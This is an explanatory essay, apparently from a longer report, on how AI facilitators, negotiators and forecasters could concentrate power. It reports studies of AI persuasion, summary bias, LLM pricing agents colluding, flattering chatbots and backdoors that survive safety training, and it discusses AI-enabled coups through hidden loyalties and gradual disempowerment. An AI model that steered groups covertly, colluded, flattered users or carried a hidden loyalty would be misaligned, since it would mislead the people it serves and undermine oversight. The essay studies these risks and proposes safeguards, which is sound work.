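An advisory consultation seems safer than a binding vote, especially while so little is known about steering. For an irreversible decision, such as releasing an engineered organism, it might be reasonable to let a consultation delay the decision. A mistaken delay usually does less harm than a mistaken release, though it could do serious harm if the organism were a vaccine.

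### Do companies consult people to look legitimate?

Critics of corporate consultations sometimes call them participation-washing, a term that Mona Sloane and colleagues discussed in 2020. They accuse companies of inviting the public to talk, publicising the event as democratic, and keeping every important decision for themselves. A reader of the Collective Intelligence Project's announcement made a similar complaint, arguing that people already distrusted the companies the project had joined. Another reader objected to how tightly the organisers control who takes part and what participants discuss.

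The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* explains that the forum would gather feedback on questions the AI industry was considering. According to Meta, the guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither question covers whether companies should build more capable agents at all, or how fast. Yet in Anthropic's survey, 27% of Americans put slowing AI development for safety among their top three ways to make AI benefit humanity. Participants with that view could discuss features such as approval buttons, but the main questions gave them little opportunity to say that AI development should slow down.

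In the organisers' defence, Stanford designed the forum, and outside groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the briefing materials for balance. Companies have also published unflattering results, including that only 15% of Americans trust them to make decisions about AI. Without such exercises, companies would settle the same questions by themselves. Tech Policy Press has published a broader defence of letting the public help govern AI. It cites the Stanford and Anthropic exercises and reports that people are open to many uses of AI chatbots as long as they are properly informed.

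These replies answer the charge of bias better than the charge that consultations have no effect. Even a fair discussion can be only for show if no decision depends on it. The Living Library describes a technical paper by Malkin and Alnemr that examines deliberative projects driven by large technology companies, including who commissioned them, what their remit was and what came out of them. These details are useful for judging any consultation, and a sponsor could publish the first two at the start.

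A company could do more to show that it is sincere. Before a forum, it could name a decision it has not yet made, such as whether its agents may spend money without approval, and state which results would change its plans. Afterwards, it could publish what it did and why. If participants asked for something expensive and the company did it, it would be hard to argue that the forum was participation-washing.

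## How such tools could concentrate control

Tools meant to help groups decide could shift power to a few people in several ways. A company that consults the public about AI can ignore the answer, and if it supplies the software, it could also influence the answer. Wealthy parties could use better tools to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Small groups could use such tools to fix prices or plan a coup. People could also hand one decision after another to AI until they controlled very little, even if nobody had planned it. There is good evidence for some of the steps involved but almost none for others.

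### When the operator steers

Suppose a company supplies the AI facilitator for an international panel that must decide whether laboratories should pause a line of research. The company could gain power over the decision like this:

1. Its system chooses the questions, summarises what members say and decides which option they see first.
2. These choices change how some members vote.
3. The members don't notice.
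4. Other panels adopt the same system, so the company influences many decisions.

Operators of AI consultations already make the choices in the first step. Ravi and colleagues mention earlier concerns that using language models to process opinions on Polis could lead to "excessive concentration of interpretive power".

Experiments show that summaries can change what people think. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), researchers chose the position each summary took on a public issue. People who read the summaries ended up closer to that position than people who saw none, and their attitudes moved more when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle.

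Summaries can also influence readers when nobody has chosen a slant. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 people read accounts by GPT-4o or Wikipedia of events such as the 1919 Seattle General Strike. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) reports that even GPT-4o's answers to simple factual queries shifted readers' opinions, though the effects were modest. Shoppers in another experiment were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself, because the summary was more positive, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*

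A summary can also bias a discussion by leaving out some people's views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions and tested how well 18 models summarised them. The models tended to under-represent minority views, and the order of the opinions affected the summaries. Another model scored the summaries, and its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48).

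*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found similar problems in summaries of European Parliament debates. Models gave too little space to people who spoke in the middle of a debate, and they represented speakers of less widely used languages less faithfully, even when working from official translations. Summarising in stages reduced the first problem but not the second. On the international panel, a delegate from a small country could therefore lose influence without the company intending it.

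Members may not notice any of this. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes evidence that people resist opposing views less when they come from a chatbot, because they think it is less biased than a person and less intent on persuading them. This may reduce hostility between opponents, but it also makes a biased system harder to detect. The system doesn't have to state an opinion to influence people. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views* (2025) reports on a University of Washington study in which deliberately biased chatbots often tried to persuade people by changing how they framed a topic.

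Nobody has yet shown one operator steering many panels, but a small effect can decide a close vote. If a panel of 100 votes 52 to 48 for a pause, changing three votes reverses the result.

### How well AI persuades when it tries

An operator could also secretly instruct a facilitator to argue for one side. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against people who are unusually good at persuasion. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

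In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Nobody told them which kind of persuader they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

AI moved people about 13 points further than the neutral chat did. Every group of human persuaders did worse:

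| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. 43 of them were coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. After the researchers allowed for luck, none of the human persuaders did better than the average AI.

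AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. These limits also cut the checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very poor at telling when a persuader's claims were false.

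In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years.

These effects mostly wore off. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

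The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers by text. Politicians, experienced negotiators or trusted friends might be more persuasive, and so might people talking face to face.

The study's AI persuaders were instructed to argue for one side, and nobody else was in the conversation to disagree. The 13-point shift in opinion is therefore a better guide to what a dishonest operator could achieve, particularly with a tool that interviews each member in private, than to what an honest mediator would do. The nearest evidence for a facilitator without such instructions is the shift in charity allocations that Parisi and colleagues measured, which was smaller and less certain.

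The results suggest that a panel could limit the length of a facilitator's messages, although participants in the charity study preferred the wordier models. The panel could also wait before an irreversible vote, so that some of the effect of a persuasive conversation wears off. Nobody knows how long it would need to wait, because the researchers did not measure opinions between the conversation and the follow-up months later.

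### Better tools for those who can pay

Unequal access would concentrate power if better tools won better results, rich parties got them first, and each win made the next one easier.

The evidence is mixed on whether better tools give their users an advantage. In Anthropic's simulated markets, people with weaker agents got worse prices without realising it. But in Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, more capable models did not reliably get a larger share of the gains. Good forecasting does not yet require a large budget, since Jeffrey Liang's cheap system beat well-funded startups. There seems to be no experiment in which one side of a serious negotiation had a much better forecaster than the other.

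A more plausible concern is that powerful parties would get the best tools first. 80,000 Hours expects this to happen by default, and warns that in extreme cases an advantage in forecasting or negotiation could help a group seize power. Forethought notes that facilitation, arbitration and negotiation could need a lot of computing power, so wealthy users might benefit while whole societies lagged behind. Some advantages may also come from how developers train a model. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* quotes researchers who warn that powerful actors with privileged access to techniques for making AI more persuasive could use them to shape public opinion. The researchers add that small groups could use the same techniques to get around the safeguards on the largest commercial models.

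Forethought also describes "charter tech", which would read an organisation's rules, predict how people might exploit them and suggest safer ones. If all members of a treaty organisation had it, they could repair a weak voting rule together, but a member with sole access could exploit the weakness before the others noticed.

How far an early advantage grows depends on what the extra wealth can buy. Suppose two rivals start with 100 each, and their deals each year create gains worth a tenth of their combined wealth. If one has a better negotiator and takes 60% of the gains, it will own about 56% of the total after ten years. Its share will never exceed 60% unless its wealth also buys it an even better negotiator.

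Equal access to AI tools would still leave their suppliers with power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a dispute rely on the same few AI companies, those companies could influence the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

### Small groups against everyone else

Conspirators have to find one another, agree on a plan, keep it secret and stop anyone from defecting. The proposed tools could help with all of this.

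Forethought sketches a networking tool that would learn what each person wants and look for others who might help. If the tool shared this information widely, companies or governments could use the information for surveillance. If it kept the information completely private, criminals could use the tool to find accomplices. Forethought is not sure how best to deal with this.

Once the conspirators have met, AI delegates could negotiate for them in confidence, and an AI inspector could check that they keep their promises. A monitor that makes cheating unprofitable can sustain an agreement between two laboratories to pause their work. It can equally well stop two companies from undercutting each other after they have secretly agreed to keep prices high at every customer's expense.

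Pricing software has already raised suspicions of collusion. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords, alleging that it used competitors' confidential data to reduce competition. RealPage denied breaking the law. The same year, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that pricing agents built on language models could arrive at prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. These cases suggest that collusion might not require a confidential mediator, since neither involved one.

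It would be particularly hard to tell whether AI companies were colluding. They might agree to slow down because they fear a disaster or because slowing down protects their profits, and their behaviour might look the same to an outsider either way. A regulator would have even less evidence if the companies had negotiated through a confidential mediator.

Better coordination among some people can leave a group as a whole no better off. Suppose three laboratories vote on how to divide 90 units of shared computing power, and at first each gets 30. If two of them can make a secret deal, they can vote themselves 45 each and leave the third with nothing. 80,000 Hours quotes a warning about this problem from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin says that everyone coordinating is much better than everyone acting alone, but that each step towards more coordination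 isn't necessarily an improvement.

### Seizing power with fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove one of the main protections against a small group seizing a country. Coup leaders have always needed many soldiers to follow their orders and many officials to keep the government running, and any of these people can refuse. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, for example, elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

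AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would reduce the need for human help. Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers:

- A head of government or a company could make AI systems openly loyal to them, and then replace people who might have refused an illegal order.
- Someone could build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that other people believed were serving the public.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

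The argument depends mainly on AI that can replace officials and security forces, which is far more than a facilitator or forecaster can do. But tools for group decisions could still help concentrate control. Plotters could use confidential negotiation tools to agree on who would get what afterwards, when disagreement over this might otherwise cause many conspiracies to fail. An AI mediator or inspector with a hidden loyalty would be especially dangerous if several governments trusted it with their secrets.

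No one has carried out a coup of this kind. It is well established that coups need human cooperation. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere also showed that a hidden behaviour deliberately trained into a model could survive standard safety training. But the idea that AI could replace enough people for a coup to succeed is still a prediction.

### Handing over decisions gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without any plot. Their argument goes roughly like this:

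1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role.
3. Companies and states that insist on keeping people in charge fall behind those that don't.
4. People lose the influence that came from being needed.
5. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to defend in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.
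6. Eventually people can't reverse the process.

Governments and economies depend on people today. Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues also cite historical research suggesting that states expanded education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers.

Their main example of the loss of influence is the rentier state, which gets much of its money from something like oil instead of taxing its citizens. Such states often have less need to listen to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be in a similar position. Norway is a counterexample, since it has a lot of oil and is very democratic, but it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil. This suggests that good institutions can survive such a change in funding, at least when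 people are still needed as workers and officials.

The pressure to hand over more decisions is the part of the argument most relevant to tools for collective judgement. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law means. Each request might be sensible, because the AI is faster and makes fewer mistakes. The politicians would still vote, but might no longer understand what they were voting on. If another AI then reviewed the decision, the oversight would depend on AI too. In the mildest version of this future, people are rich but have little influence, and in the worst they can't afford the land and energy they need to live.

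These tools could also help people resist the change. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would be able to coordinate against it. A good mediator or forecaster might help them notice it and agree on limits, though using one would mean relying more on AI.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that both assume AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stalled while people were still better at some important work, they would keep some of their influence. The scenarios' argument would also fail if governments restricted how far employers and officials could rely on AI.

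David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, faced another objection at the Seoul workshop in July 2026. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, its representative asked why the paper's prediction should be more accurate than that of Thomas Malthus, who expected the population to outgrow its food supply and did not foresee synthetic fertiliser. The comparison is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, but it doesn't show which step in the paper's argument is wrong.

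Duvenaud put the chance that things go well at about one in five, a personal judgement with no record of similar cases to check it against. He thinks making each AI model behave is not enough, and that the larger task is to keep civilisation as a whole working for people. He worried most about incentives, because a government that answers to its citizens may fall behind one that puts growth first.

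### Would the proposed safeguards work?

80,000 Hours thinks that truly malicious actors are not that common, and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstandings, unforeseen consequences or a failure to find a better deal. Because such tools are meant to solve these problems, it expects the tools to prevent more harm than they cause. It also thinks people may be more willing to cooperate if AI makes everyone much richer.

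This is probably right about most users and most decisions. But if 50 organisations could each use AI to seize power, and each had a 1% chance of trying, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them tried. Some dangers also don't require malice. A company can steer a discussion by accident, a negotiator can exploit a weaker opponent out of ordinary ambition, and gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone having bad intentions.

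Forethought accepts that the danger is serious and proposes building "defense-favoured" tools, which would help society protect itself more than they would help someone attack it. It argues that somebody will build coordination tools anyway, so careful people should start early and influence which versions spread. It is more worried about confidential tools than about open facilitation and charter tech that everyone can use, which it considers fairly safe. However, rival laboratories and governments may need the confidential tools most, because they won't negotiate or accept inspection if doing so reveals their secrets.

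A facilitator can be safer if it has less information and writes to the whole group. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, the facilitator had no access to the candidates' ratings, so its operator could not have used them to push a favourite. Participants rated the version that wrote to the whole group higher than the equally effective private version on seven of eight questions. Group messages also give members a chance to notice if the facilitator is pushing them.

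80,000 Hours recommends making the tools widely available and equipping important institutions to use them, so that no single group gets too far ahead. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasive AI could help small charities and activists compete with wealthier rivals. Wide access is the most direct way to address unequal access, but it also gives conspirators the tools and could speed up the shift from human decisions to automated ones.

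Using several providers would make it harder for one company to steer everybody. It would help less if their models shared biases, and models from different companies often do share errors. Competition can also reward flattery. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites evidence that flattering chatbots endorse users' views almost 50% more than other people do, and that users trust these chatbots more. A provider that challenged its users might therefore lose them to one that always agreed with them.

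Public audits could catch some kinds of steering. Auditors could give a system the same opinions in a different order, or swap the names of two countries, and see whether its summary changed. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends that evaluators measure the quality of a discussion instead of user satisfaction, and that people keep overseeing the process.

AI could also help audit governments and companies. Forethought suggests having AI systems compare an institution's public statements with its confidential records and pass serious discrepancies to human investigators. Its example is the British Post Office, which relied on a faulty computer system called Horizon while hundreds of people were wrongly prosecuted. Such a tool might have exposed the problem earlier. But an institution could feed it false records, and somebody could use it to ruin a department's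 reputation over ordinary mistakes. Forethought suggests letting the accused respond with further evidence.

The last safeguard is to let people confirm whatever a system submits in their name, as Team Mirai does. Participants in Seoul thought this could reduce bias. Confirmation covers only what goes into a consultation, so a later summary can still leave the person's view out. It also works only if people check, and very few Habermolt users corrected their agents.

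| Safeguard | Operator steers the group | Unequal access | Small groups conspire | People hand over decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors are uncommon | Little help: steering can be accidental | Little help: ambition is enough | Some help, but one group may be enough | No help: nobody needs to mean harm |
| Tools that favour defence | Helps if members can see what the tool does | Helps if everyone gets the tool | Helps with open tools, less with confidential ones | Little help |
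| Wide access | Little help: the supplier still controls the tool | Strong help | Helps both conspirators and those trying to stop them | Could make it faster |
| Several providers | Helps if their models really differ | Helps if competition lowers prices | Makes a single hidden loyalty less dangerous | Little help: competition drives the process |
| Public audit | Strong help if auditors can run their own tests | Reveals the gap without closing it | Helps if auditors can see confidential deals | Shows who is really deciding |
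| Personal confirmation | Protects what people submit, not the summary | No help | No help | Helps if people actually check |

No safeguard helps much with all four dangers. Handing decisions over to AI is the hardest to prevent, because most safeguards limit what particular operators or users can do, while the pressure to hand decisions over comes from competition between them. A law requiring people to make certain decisions themselves might work better, but a country that passed one would worry about falling behind countries that hadn't.

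### Restricting a technology and sharing power over it

The Collective Intelligence Project argues that societies have repeatedly sacrificed progress, safety or public participation when governing powerful technologies. It calls this the "transformative technology trilemma" and describes three ways of getting it wrong:

| Approach | What it sacrifices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalist acceleration | Safety | Startups compete to edit genes, and one of them alters a pathogen |
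| Authoritarian technocracy | Participation | A few trusted bodies control the technology and watch everyone else |
| Shared stagnation | Progress | The public keeps its say, but useful medicines or energy sources never arrive |

The organisation doesn't think these sacrifices are always necessary. It hopes that better ways of making collective decisions would allow all three, and wants any remaining trade-offs to rest on evidence and on what people want. This is more an aim than a finding, and the projects the organisation describes are experiments.

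With a technology like an engineered virus, safety and shared power seem to conflict. If many laboratories have it, any of them could cause a disaster, but if only one has it, whoever controls that laboratory has enormous power. The problem is harder with advanced AI, because people might also need access to it to defend themselves against others who have it.

One way to reduce the conflict is to separate possession of a technology from authority over its use. Suppose each of five laboratories has a 1% chance of misusing a dangerous technology. If all five have it, the chance that at least one misuses it is about 4.9%. Suppose instead that the technology is kept in one secure place, and using it requires approval from three of five independent overseers. If each overseer has a 1% chance of approving misuse, the chance that at least three approve it is about 0.001%.

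This arrangement restricts the technology while spreading power over it, but three overseers could also block a use that would save lives. The people who guard the site would have to be unable to act without permission, and the overseers would have to be independent in practice. If all five relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled that adviser might be able to get the approvals single-handedly.
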